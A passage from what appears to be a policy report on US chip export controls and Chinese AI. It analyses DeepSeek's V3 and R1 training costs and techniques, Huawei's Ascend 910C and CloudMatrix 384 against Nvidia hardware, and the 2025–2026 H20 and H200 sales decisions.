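In the Initiative, its account of Geneva and its two accounts of Lima, Beijing did not say that Chinese AI was behind. It complained of obstruction, which a country can do whether it is ahead or behind. Xi came closest in Lima, when he said that neither country should deprive the other of its right to development "so as to maintain its leading status". He was speaking about the two powers in general, and he accused the United States of protecting a lead without saying how large it was in AI.

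These official texts do not support Drexel's condition, a belief in Beijing that keeping pace was no longer feasible. But their silence does not show that China's leaders thought they were level. Their official plan since 2017 had been to make China a global leader in AI by 2030, and admitting to a serious lag would have been embarrassing at home and unhelpful in negotiations.

Western analysts are inferring how Beijing saw the lag, and they disagree. Sullivan thinks Chinese leaders were less interested than Americans in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In his view, they cared more about spreading AI through the economy, so warnings about losing control of the most advanced systems seemed abstract to them. If that's right, being behind at the frontier would have given them little reason to fear American models or to seek limits on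 them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China was so indifferent. He says it fell behind because it was short of computing power, not by choice. His evidence is largely from 2026, when leaders of Chinese labs were complaining openly about the shortage, so it may not reflect what officials believed in 2024.

The best Chinese models were more than a year behind at the time of Bletchley, but by the Paris summit DeepSeek's R1 model had convinced many people that the gap was small. Chinese officials remained interested in safety. In March 2025 China's ambassador in Washington compared AI to Pandora's box and called for cooperation on governing it. In April, after a Politburo meeting on AI, the party warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems.

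That is the opposite of what would happen if Beijing valued safety rules mainly as a way to slow a distant leader. It fits Zhao's account, in which a stronger China has less to fear from an agreement, but does not prove it. CnAISDA's founders had been at work since mid-2024, well before R1 appeared. Singer and colleagues also point out that, with better Chinese models, an accident could now begin in a Chinese lab.

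## December 2024 to early 2025: what DeepSeek's models showed about the controls

DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, on 20 January 2025. A week later, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of market value in one day. Many commentators concluded from DeepSeek's reported training cost of less than $6 million that AI would need far fewer chips than expected, and they asked what the export controls had achieved.

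DeepSeek was less of a newcomer than it seemed. It belongs to High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses AI to trade, and is run by High-Flyer's co-founder, Liang Wenfeng. According to CSIS, High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the first chip rules, and only four other Chinese companies had as many. High-Flyer's engineers had also spent years making computers respond faster, because a trading firm can profit from acting a fraction of a second before its competitors.

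### The $5.6 million training run

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. The company calculated the cost by assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
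| Post-training, which turns the model into an assistant | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

Shared among 2,048 chips, the total comes to 1,361 hours each, or about 57 days.

Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* quotes DeepSeek's statement that this excluded "prior research and ablation experiments". (An ablation experiment removes one part of a design to see how much it helps.) The total also leaves out salaries, data, the purchase of the chips, and the cost of serving users. It omits the cost of developing the early R1 models whose outputs DeepSeek used in V3's post-training. CSIS lists post-training among the omissions too, but DeepSeek's breakdown includes 5,000 hours for it.

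The consulting firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent $1.63 billion on servers, nearly 300 times the reported training cost. Both figures can be right, because the server figure is the price of equipment that the companies use for years on many projects, while the training cost is the rental value of a small part of it for two months.

V3's training can be explained without the hidden, larger run on banned chips that some commentators suspected. The model uses 37 billion weights for each token. At six operations per weight per token, the main training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so each chip averaged roughly 340 trillion operations a second. That is 35% of the H800's peak 16-bit rate, which is normal for a well-run cluster.

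Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on a similar amount of text took 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as V3, as Willison noted in *DeepSeek v3*. Llama also uses 11 times as many weights for every token, all 405 billion of them. Meta's H100s therefore did about as much arithmetic per hour as DeepSeek's H800s, and nearly all of V3's saving in chip-hours came from using fewer weights per token.

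Comparing V3 with Llama makes DeepSeek look especially efficient, because Meta had chosen a simple design that uses a lot of arithmetic. V3 took about 38,000 petaFLOP/s-days to train, a 6.4-fold reduction from the 243,000 that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier. Epoch AI also estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year, which would give a 6.8-fold reduction over that time. V3 was also better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek was probably somewhat ahead of the trend, but it had not broken it. CSIS makes the same point, and says the surprise was that the advance came from a Chinese lab.

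### How DeepSeek used the H800

V3's largest saving comes from a design called a mixture of experts. Most of the model's layers contain 256 small blocks of weights, called experts. A router selects eight of them for each token, and one additional expert processes every token. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only about one in 18 of them for each token.

This design doesn't particularly suit the H800, because it saves arithmetic, which the H800 does as fast as the H100, and adds communication, since each token's data must travel to the chips that hold its experts. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers but limited each token to experts in at most four of them. The token's data crossed the slow network between servers once per destination server, then continued over the faster links inside that server.

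DeepSeek also avoided splitting the work on a single layer among the chips in a server during training. The H800's slower links slow that method down the most. Instead, the company assigned different layers to different groups of chips, and each group passed its results to the next.

Even so, moving tokens to and from the experts took about as long as the calculations. Doing one after the other would have roughly doubled the training time. DeepSeek wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that pairs two batches of text so that the chips calculate on one while the other's data is in transit. DeepSeek also reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks for managing the traffic, which made about 15% of the processor unavailable for training calculations.

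V3 was also one of the first very large models trained mostly in FP8, an 8-bit format that is faster than 16-bit arithmetic but rounds more coarsely. When many numbers share one scale, a single unusually large value can push the small ones towards zero, so DeepSeek gave small groups of numbers their own scales. It also regularly moved running totals into a more precise format and kept sensitive parts of the model at 16 or 32 bits. In trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit numbers.

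Another DeepSeek technique, "multi-head latent attention", compresses the results the model stores for each token as it runs. With V3's dimensions, a standard design would store 32,768 numbers per token in each of 61 layers, or about 4 megabytes per token at 16 bits. DeepSeek's design stores 576 numbers per layer, or about 70 kilobytes per token. A conversation of 10,000 tokens then needs 0.7 gigabytes instead of 40. The chip also reads less data to produce each new token.

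The H800 had as much memory as the H100, so this compression didn't make up for anything Nvidia had removed. DeepSeek had already used it in its V2 model in May 2024, and it helped start a price war among Chinese AI companies. Jiang reports in *DeepSeek paper offers new details* that a later paper co-written by Liang attributed V3's low cost to designing the model around its hardware.

### What R1 added

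With R1, DeepSeek showed that it could also build a model that reasons at length before it answers, like OpenAI's o1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the company started from V3 before its post-training and gave it problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a simple program scored them, for example by comparing them with the known solution or running the code.

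The training then made the better answers more likely. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and score 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The more common method trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the scores. Using the group average instead saves the memory and computing that the second model would need.

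The first version, R1-Zero, learned without human examples of reasoning. Its answers became longer, and it went back to check its own work more often. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its text was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For R1, the team added thousands of readable examples, further training on about 800,000 selected answers, and a second round of reinforcement learning.

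Guo and colleagues reported the scores in the table. They took o1's scores from OpenAI's published results because they had difficulty using the model from mainland China.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics (%) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (%) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
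| SWE-bench Verified, software repair (%) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts (%) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and nearly matched it in competitive programming, but correctly answered far fewer questions about obscure facts. OpenAI had previewed o1 the previous September and had already announced its successor, o3.

A later version of the paper puts R1's extra training at 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 rate, about 5% of V3's training cost. The figure covers training R1-Zero and R1 and creating training data, but not V3 or the team's preliminary experiments on A100s.

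DeepSeek may also have benefited indirectly from American computing power. OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had "inappropriately distilled" its models, meaning that DeepSeek had trained its own models on their outputs. CSIS considers the evidence strong, because early DeepSeek models often identified themselves as ChatGPT. Guo and colleagues instead point to web pages in V3's training data that contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and say they didn't deliberately add such data in the final phase of V3's main training. A model trained on those pages might also call itself ChatGPT, so that behaviour alone doesn't prove deliberate distillation. To the extent that DeepSeek did rely on such outputs, its costs understate what it would take to reach the same level without a stronger model to learn from.

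### What the models implied for the controls

One Chinese state media outlet presented DeepSeek's success as proof that China could break through the restrictions. *Deepseek* (2025), published by the London defence think tank RUSI, was more cautious. It said that the controls had "only delayed, not stopped" Chinese innovation and that Washington would have to rethink its strategy. But delay was part of what Washington wanted. Sullivan had said in 2022 that the aim was to keep the largest possible lead. R1 showed that the US lead in reasoning models was down to months, but not how large it would have been without the controls.

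CSIS attributed much of DeepSeek's success to a gap in the October 2022 rule, which still allowed sales of Nvidia's A800 and H800. Former officials told CSIS that the government knew by December 2022 that these sales would undermine the policy, but did not stop them until October 2023. V3 was trained on H800s, a chip that Chinese companies could legally buy during those months. On this view, DeepSeek's models provide little evidence about the stricter 2023 rule, because Chinese labs were still training on chips from before it.

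The timing supports that interpretation, but it could be used to explain any result, since any Chinese success could be attributed to the old rule and any failure to the new one. It is testable only if it predicts that Chinese labs would fall further behind as training runs outgrew their older chips.

It would also be weaker if DeepSeek had relied on smuggled chips. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, wrote that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had at least 10,000 banned H100s, and some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek had trained R1 on them. DeepSeek says it used 512 H800s. The analyst Ben Thompson pointed out that V3's design makes most sense for chips with slow links. That is good evidence about V3, but DeepSeek could still have used other chips for experiments or for serving users.

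American companies benefited in some ways from DeepSeek's efficiency. DeepSeek published its methods, so a company with ten times as many chips could apply them to a much larger model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that "the gains in cost efficiency end up entirely devoted to training smarter models". In line with this, the big American data-centre companies Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon announced plans to spend nearly 50% more in 2025 than in 2024.

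This argument is strongest for frontier training, where more computing power usually produces a better model. It is weaker for uses that need only a certain level of ability. A military customer or company that needs a model only as good as R1 benefits from cheaper training and free weights even if someone else has a stronger model.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's success reinforces the case for export controls* went further, warning that China would quickly overtake the United States without controls. Its scenario had tens of millions of Nvidia's best chips flowing into China. Nvidia's limited supply would have kept the number much smaller, but most of the chips sold to China would otherwise have gone to American buyers.

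R1 increased the need for chips in one respect, because a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning uses much more computing power per answer. After R1's release, DeepSeek suffered outages and temporarily stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought a shortage of computing capacity was far more likely.

### Liang Wenfeng on chips

In July 2024, before DeepSeek became famous, Liang told an interviewer that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". CSIS also reports Liang saying that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power for the same results, and interprets this as the extra computing needed when using H800s. That seems too much to be explained by the H800's slower links alone, since the H800s used to train V3 did about as much arithmetic per hour as Meta's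 H100s.

Longer remarks surfaced in July 2026, when a purported transcript of a May investor meeting leaked online, as Trivium China reported in *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026). In the minutes described by Zhang Yushuo in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Liang attributes every Chinese disadvantage in talent, models and applications to a lack of computing resources. According to the minutes, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most delivered in the previous two months.

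Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes when Zhang's article appeared. According to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026), DeepSeek paused a fundraising round, partly because Liang was frustrated by reports about the meeting. That suggests the remarks had some basis, but Bloomberg, which published Fan and Li's story, had not verified the transcript.

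If the 20,000 figure is right, SemiAnalysis's 2025 estimate is probably too high. The chips it listed add up to about 28,000 H100-equivalents, while the minutes imply that DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 until spring 2026. High-Flyer's chips may explain part of the difference, since SemiAnalysis counted both companies. Liang was also asking for money to buy computing capacity, which gave him a reason to emphasise the shortage.

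The transcript isn't entirely consistent about chips. In the partial translation in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), Liang calls high-quality labelled data a major weakness and says that neither money nor chips limit how fast DeepSeek can produce more of it.

### Did scarcity breed efficiency?

Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, called China's gains in efficiency "a direct response to the escalating export restrictions". Liang offered some support for this view when he purportedly told investors that American companies are worse at controlling costs "because they don't have to do it".

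CSIS objects that every leading lab was already trying to become more efficient, and that High-Flyer had been doing so before the controls. V3's techniques support a narrower version of Angela Zhang's claim. The H800's slow links gave DeepSeek a clear reason to avoid splitting layers across the chips in a server and to run communication and calculation at the same time. But these measures mostly recovered performance that the export rules had taken away. V3's mixture-of-experts design and compressed memory save money on any chip, including an H100. A general shortage of chips may have made DeepSeek pursue them harder, but other labs had the same financial reason to use them.

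The origins of the techniques also count against a strong version of the claim. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training advances used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek developed only 5 of the 17 listed for V3, and Barnett thinks even that may overstate its share, because companies tend to cite their own work.

Barnett estimated how much computing the original researchers had used for each advance. About half the advances would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s, or more total computing than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Nine needed almost no total computing, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and didn't require training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips for a short test. Barnett concludes that limits on computing alone,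 including the American export controls, would not slow algorithmic progress much.

The result weakens the idea that controls prevent such innovation more than the idea that they encourage it. Barnett looked at research done when computing was fairly plentiful and explicitly allows that scarcity might make researchers more creative. The estimates also count only published experiments, leaving out failures and most of the work of proving that an idea still works in a very large model. A shortage may hurt that later work most. High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s were equivalent to about 3,200 H100s, so DeepSeek never faced anything like an eight-chip limit. In the leaked transcript, Liang similarly says that exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips.

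*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* comes closer to testing whether the controls changed what Chinese developers did. It tracks forks, which are copies of a software project that programmers make to modify it. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for language-model projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. After 2022, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need less computing power, such as compressing models and adjusting only a small part of their weights.

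We would expect both changes if restrictions pushed Chinese developers towards efficiency, but the changes could have other causes. ChatGPT appeared soon after the first chip rules and drew researchers everywhere into language models. Chinese companies also had less money than American ones, which would have encouraged cheaper methods even without a chip shortage. In addition, a fork indicates interest in a project rather than a new idea.

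Chip scarcity may also produce fewer advances as research requires more computing power. In Barnett's data, the hardware used to develop a typical advance roughly doubled each year. If that continued, the median advance would require about 1,000 H100s by 2028. Limits on chips that had left most earlier research possible could then begin to slow the discovery of new methods as well as the training of large models.

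## 2025: the Ascend 910C and CloudMatrix 384 compared with the H100

On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Huawei announced that its cloud service was running a smaller model derived from R1 on Ascend chips. It didn't say which Ascend chips, but its newest was the 910C, which began shipping in large numbers around then. The 910C's specifications were much closer to the H100's than the 910B's had been. Huawei also sold it in a 384-chip system, CloudMatrix 384, which had a higher total arithmetic rate than Nvidia's best rack.

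### Two dies in one package

Huawei got most of the improvement by putting two dies, each about as fast as a 910B, in one package. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes two identical dies joined by a fast link and surrounded by eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Most of the 910C figures below are SemiAnalysis estimates reported in *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* (Tom's Hardware). The 8-bit rate follows from the efficiency figures in Zuo and colleagues' paper.

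| Property | Ascend 910C | H100 (SXM version) | 910C relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit rate (trillion operations per second) | about 780 | 989 | 0.79 |
| 8-bit rate (trillion operations per second) | about 1,500 | 1,979 | 0.76 |
| Memory capacity | 128 GB | 80 GB | 1.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 0.96 |
| Links to other chips, both directions | 700 to 800 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 0.8 to 0.9 |

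Other sources give slightly different 16-bit rates. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists 379 trillion operations a second per die, or 758 trillion per chip, for dies with 25 active cores. Zuo and colleagues describe 24 cores per die, and their figures imply about 752 trillion per chip. CSET's formula for the 910B gives the same result for 48 cores at 1.8 GHz. The highest published figure is 800 trillion, so the chip's 16-bit rate is between 0.76 and 0.81 times the H100's.

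Xue and colleagues at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen made one of the few sets of measurements from outside Huawei. They reached about 324 trillion operations a second in large matrix multiplications, apparently on one die, which is 86% of the die's peak. Their study was on scientific computing, though, and language models also require moving data between chips and doing operations other than matrix multiplication.

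Huawei made up for an older manufacturing process by using more silicon. If each of the 910C's two dies is as large as CSIS's estimate for the 910B, 666 mm², they total about 1,330 mm², compared with 814 mm² for the H100. The 910C would then do about half as much arithmetic per square millimetre as the H100. Its memory is also older, so it needs eight stacks at 0.4 TB/s each to come close to the bandwidth of the H100's five at 0.67 TB/s each.

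For the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example, a 910C would need about 22 milliseconds to read the weights for one token, almost the same time as an H100. It would have 58 gigabytes left for users' stored results, compared with 10 on the H100. But the developer would probably have to split the model between the chip's two dies, because each has only 64 gigabytes and Huawei's serving software treats them as separate processors.

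The 910C also lacks FP8, the 8-bit format in which DeepSeek did most of V3's training. It supports INT8 instead, whose values are evenly spaced, while FP8 has finer steps near zero and a wider range. A developer can convert a finished model from FP8 to INT8, and according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, DeepSeek has done so to run its models on 910Cs. Training is harder to convert, and a developer who has to train in 16 bits on a 910C gets only about 40% of the H100's peak FP8 rate.

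### The parts inside

In February 2025, Tom's Hardware reported that SMIC made the 910C's dies. Eight months later, Bloomberg Government reported that a TechInsights teardown had instead found TSMC dies in several samples. The memory was HBM2E, an older type, from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, according to GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’*.

SemiAnalysis had drawn a similar conclusion in April. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) said that every 910B and 910C acquired by the US government, TechInsights and others contained TSMC dies. It estimated that Huawei had enough of these dies for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. SMIC's share remains unknown.

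Patel and colleagues also estimated that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million memory stacks, mostly from Samsung, before the December 2024 rule on memory. At eight per chip, that is enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. They say more arrived afterwards because the rule exempted memory already packaged with a processor. In their account, a distributor sold Samsung's stacks to a design company, which had them attached to a cheap logic die with weak solder. Chinese buyers could then melt the solder and recover the memory. Samsung told Wccftech that it "strictly complies" with US export rules.

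### Where "60% of an H100" came from

Articles about the 910C often report that it has 60% of the H100's inference performance, and usually credit DeepSeek with the test. The earliest trace of the figure is a post on X by Yuchen Jin, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei adds DeepSeek-optimized inference support for its Ascend AI GPUs*. Jin attributed the figure to developers' experience and added that hand-written code gave better results. In the quoted remarks, Jin doesn't specify the model, number format, response time or number of users served.

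Jin did not speak for DeepSeek. Hyperbolic (2024), a company that provides AI computing, lists Jin as its co-founder and chief technology officer. But an article from AGIHunt, an account on the Chinese app WeChat, presented the 60% figure as DeepSeek's own finding, as Qi reported in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* then described "testing by DeepSeek" and referred to "DeepSeek's Yuchen Jin". TrendForce's *DeepSeek Reportedly Reveals Huawei’s Ascend 910C Reaches 60% of NVIDIA H100’s Inference* repeated the claim, citing Tom's Hardware and another site that had relied on AGIHunt. Tom's Hardware still attributed the figure to DeepSeek's tests in 2026.

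XPU.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* instead attributes the 60% figure to DeepSeek reports that have since been deleted. DeepSeek may therefore have tested the chip, but no such test has surfaced, and the figure is best treated as one engineer's summary of what developers were saying in January 2025.

The figure was plausible at the time, since immature software could explain a result below the 76 to 81% implied by peak arithmetic rates. It may also have gone out of date quickly. In a September speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu said that the company's engineers had worked until the end of April on making inference on the 910B and 910C keep up with customers' needs.

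### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei launched the system behind CloudMatrix 384 in March 2025 under the name Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD. Twelve of its 16 racks hold 32 Ascend chips each, and the other four hold network switches. Copper cables can carry data at the speeds the system needs only over short distances, so Huawei connected the racks with optical fibre. The system needs 6,912 transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back.

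The switches can carry all the chips' traffic even when every chip is sending at full speed. Zuo and colleagues report that a chip loses less than 3% of its bandwidth when it communicates with a chip in another server rather than one in its own. In Nvidia's design, bandwidth drops sharply once data leaves a group of 72 chips. A bigger group helps with mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek's, because their experts are spread over many chips.

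In 2022, Nvidia had announced a comparable system that connected 256 H100s with optical links. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia never put it into production because its many optical transceivers made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. They think Huawei is a generation behind in chips but arguably a generation ahead in this kind of network.

The table compares CloudMatrix 384 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100. The figures are those SemiAnalysis first published, as reported by Tom's Hardware. The power figures cover the whole system, including networking.

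| Property | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Per Nvidia chip | Per Huawei chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 180 quadrillion | 300 quadrillion | 2,500 trillion | 780 trillion |
| Memory capacity | 13.8 TB | 49.2 TB | 192 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 576 TB/s | 1,229 TB/s | 8.0 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s |
| Power | 145 kW | 559 kW | 2.0 kW | 1.5 kW |
| 16-bit operations per second per watt | 1.24 trillion | 0.54 trillion | 1.24 trillion | 0.54 trillion |

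Huawei's system has 1.7 times the arithmetic rate of Nvidia's but draws 3.9 times the power, so it uses 2.3 times as much power per operation. A later version of the SemiAnalysis article gives the two power figures as 4.1 and 2.5. CloudMatrix has the same peak 16-bit rate as about 300 of the older H100s.

Xu said Huawei had delivered more than 300 of these systems to over 20 customers by September 2025. Three hundred full systems would contain about 115,000 chips, with the same combined peak 16-bit computing rate as about 91,000 H100s.

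### When the extra power matters

Electricity adds little to the cost of a CloudMatrix. Nvidia racks with the same total arithmetic rate would draw about 242 kW, which is 317 kW less than the CloudMatrix. Tom's Hardware reports electricity prices as low as $56 per megawatt-hour in some Chinese regions. At that price, the extra power would cost about $156,000 a year. The 384 chips would cost more than $6 million even at the $16,000 reported for the 910B, which has half as many dies as the 910C.

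China isn't generally short of electricity. Patel and colleagues estimate that since 2011 it has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid has. They think a shortage of chips limits Chinese AI much more than a shortage of power does. Chinese buyers also couldn't legally get the more efficient Nvidia rack, so for them the relevant comparison was between Huawei's system and other chips they could buy.

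Efficiency matters more where electricity is expensive or a site has a fixed power connection. With 100 megawatts, leaving aside cooling, an operator could run about 180 CloudMatrix systems or 690 of Nvidia's racks, and the Nvidia racks would do more than twice as much arithmetic. A company planning a very large training cluster using CloudMatrix would therefore need more power or have to spread the work over several sites.

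Huawei's racks may be easier to cool than Nvidia's for an operator with plenty of floor space. CloudMatrix produces far more heat in total, but it averages only 35 kW per rack, compared with 145 kW for Nvidia's.

### Huawei's serving test

Zuo and colleagues tested how quickly CloudMatrix could serve DeepSeek-R1. Most of them work for Huawei, and the others for SiliconFlow, a Chinese AI company. The test used 256 of the system's chips, 96 for reading prompts (prefill) and 160 for producing answers (decode). Each of the 320 dies on those 160 decode chips held one expert per layer, so no die had to run several in turn.

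The table compares their results with published figures for the H100 running SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. The efficiency rows show each chip's speed divided by its peak 8-bit rate in trillions of operations per second.

| Measure | 910C | H100 | 910C relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, tokens per second per chip | 5,655 | 6,288 | 0.90 |
| Decode, tokens per second per chip | 1,943 | 2,172 | 0.89 |
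| Prefill efficiency | 3.76 | 3.18 | 1.18 |
| Decode efficiency | 1.29 | 1.10 | 1.17 |

Each 910C was about 10% slower than an H100, but it produced more tokens per second relative to its lower peak arithmetic rate. Tom's Hardware reported that the paper had found CloudMatrix could outperform the H100, which is true only on this measure of efficiency. The measure is a poor way to judge decode, which depends mostly on memory bandwidth. Relative to bandwidth, the H100 was slightly more efficient, producing 648 tokens a second per terabyte per second, compared with 607 for the 910C.

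The paper's abstract gives a higher prefill speed of 6,688 tokens a second, a projection that assumes the work is spread perfectly evenly among the experts. Under the same assumption the H100 reaches 7,417, so the ratio stays at 0.90.

Zuo and colleagues didn't run the two chips side by side, and the conditions differed a little. During decoding, each 910C served 96 requests at once and took 49 milliseconds per token, while each H100 served 128 and took 56 milliseconds. Both results are based on an assumed 70% success rate for a technique that guesses an extra token ahead. When the researchers required answers at under 15 milliseconds per token, the 910C's output fell to 538 tokens a second.

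Converting R1 to INT8 did little harm to its answers. Across 16 benchmarks, the converted model never scored more than 0.8 percentage points below DeepSeek's online version, and it scored higher on five.

These results are much better documented than the 60% figure, but Huawei's engineers achieved them with software they had tuned for one model, so other users may get lower performance. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study, found that the Ascend version of vLLM, another popular serving program, has only some of the features available on Nvidia's chips, and that which ones it has varies from release to release. Xu promised in 2025 to publish most of the source code for CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, by the end of the year, which would let outside programmers fix some problems.

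### Huawei's training test

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (Huawei's Pangu Team, 2025) describes a large mixture-of-experts model that Huawei trained on its own chips. The model has 718 billion weights, 39 billion of them active for each token, and is slightly larger than DeepSeek-V3. In the team's tests it scored about as well as R1, with 81.3% on AIME 2024 compared with R1's 79.8%. The paper doesn't settle how well the 910C trains models, because the team designed the model using simulations of the older 910B.

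The team simulated about 10,000 designs to find one that suited the hardware. Ascend chips can calculate quickly relative to their memory and link speeds, so the engineers chose wider layers, which do more calculation for each byte moved. They then raised utilisation from 18.9% on about 4,000 chips to 30.0% on about 6,000. Much of the gain came from sending data while the chips were calculating, combining small operations into larger ones, and keeping the CPUs from delaying the Ascends.

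The 30% utilisation isn't comparable with the 35% calculated earlier for DeepSeek's H800s. Pangu's 6,000 chips processed 1.46 million tokens a second, or about 243 per chip. DeepSeek's H800s averaged about 1,540 each on a model of similar size, more than six times as many. If we count six operations per active weight per token, as we did for DeepSeek, each Ascend achieved 57 trillion operations a second, or 14 to 20% of a 910B's peak, depending on the version. Huawei probably counted more arithmetic for each token, such as the work of relating it to earlier ones.

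Part of DeepSeek's advantage came from using FP8, and part from a faster chip. If the Ascends were 910Bs, two of them would have processed roughly a third as many tokens as one H800. Two 910Bs have about as much silicon as one 910C, but the 910C might do better because its two dies share a package and CloudMatrix has faster links between servers. The Pangu results show that Ascend chips could train a large, capable model, but much more slowly per chip than Nvidia's.

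In 2025, three years after the H100's launch, Huawei's 910C came close to it on paper in 16-bit arithmetic, but a Blackwell chip was by then about three times as fast as the 910C. The 910C samples that TechInsights opened contained Taiwanese dies and South Korean memory. Xu said that mainland China would lag in manufacturing processes "for a relatively long time".

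## April 2025 to November 2026: Nvidia's sales to China banned, allowed and refused

While Huawei was bringing its chips closer to the H100, the American and Chinese governments were each deciding whether to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips. The US banned sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, and in December approved sales of the much faster H200. China discouraged or blocked purchases of both. In November 2026 the US also restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

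### The H20 ban and its reversal

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. On 14 April the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely, and Nvidia disclosed both notices to investors the next day. The requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. The 2023 rule had not limited either of these. The government said it was worried that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for H20s and parts it could no longer sell.

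In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences after all. Trump confirmed in August that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

Chinese officials then began to discourage purchases that Washington had just allowed. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had "backdoors" that would let outsiders track it or shut it down. Bloomberg reported in August that officials had urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker Nvidia chip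 for the Chinese market. Beijing gave most of this guidance privately, so its exact terms are hard to confirm.

Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter when the ban began to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025. That month Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. He was describing new sales of advanced AI chips. Chinese companies were still using the Nvidia chips they already had and renting others abroad.

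### Permission to sell the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 does arithmetic more than six times as fast as the H20 and has about 20% more memory bandwidth. Trump had declined to approve the B30A, a China-specific version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip, McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank.

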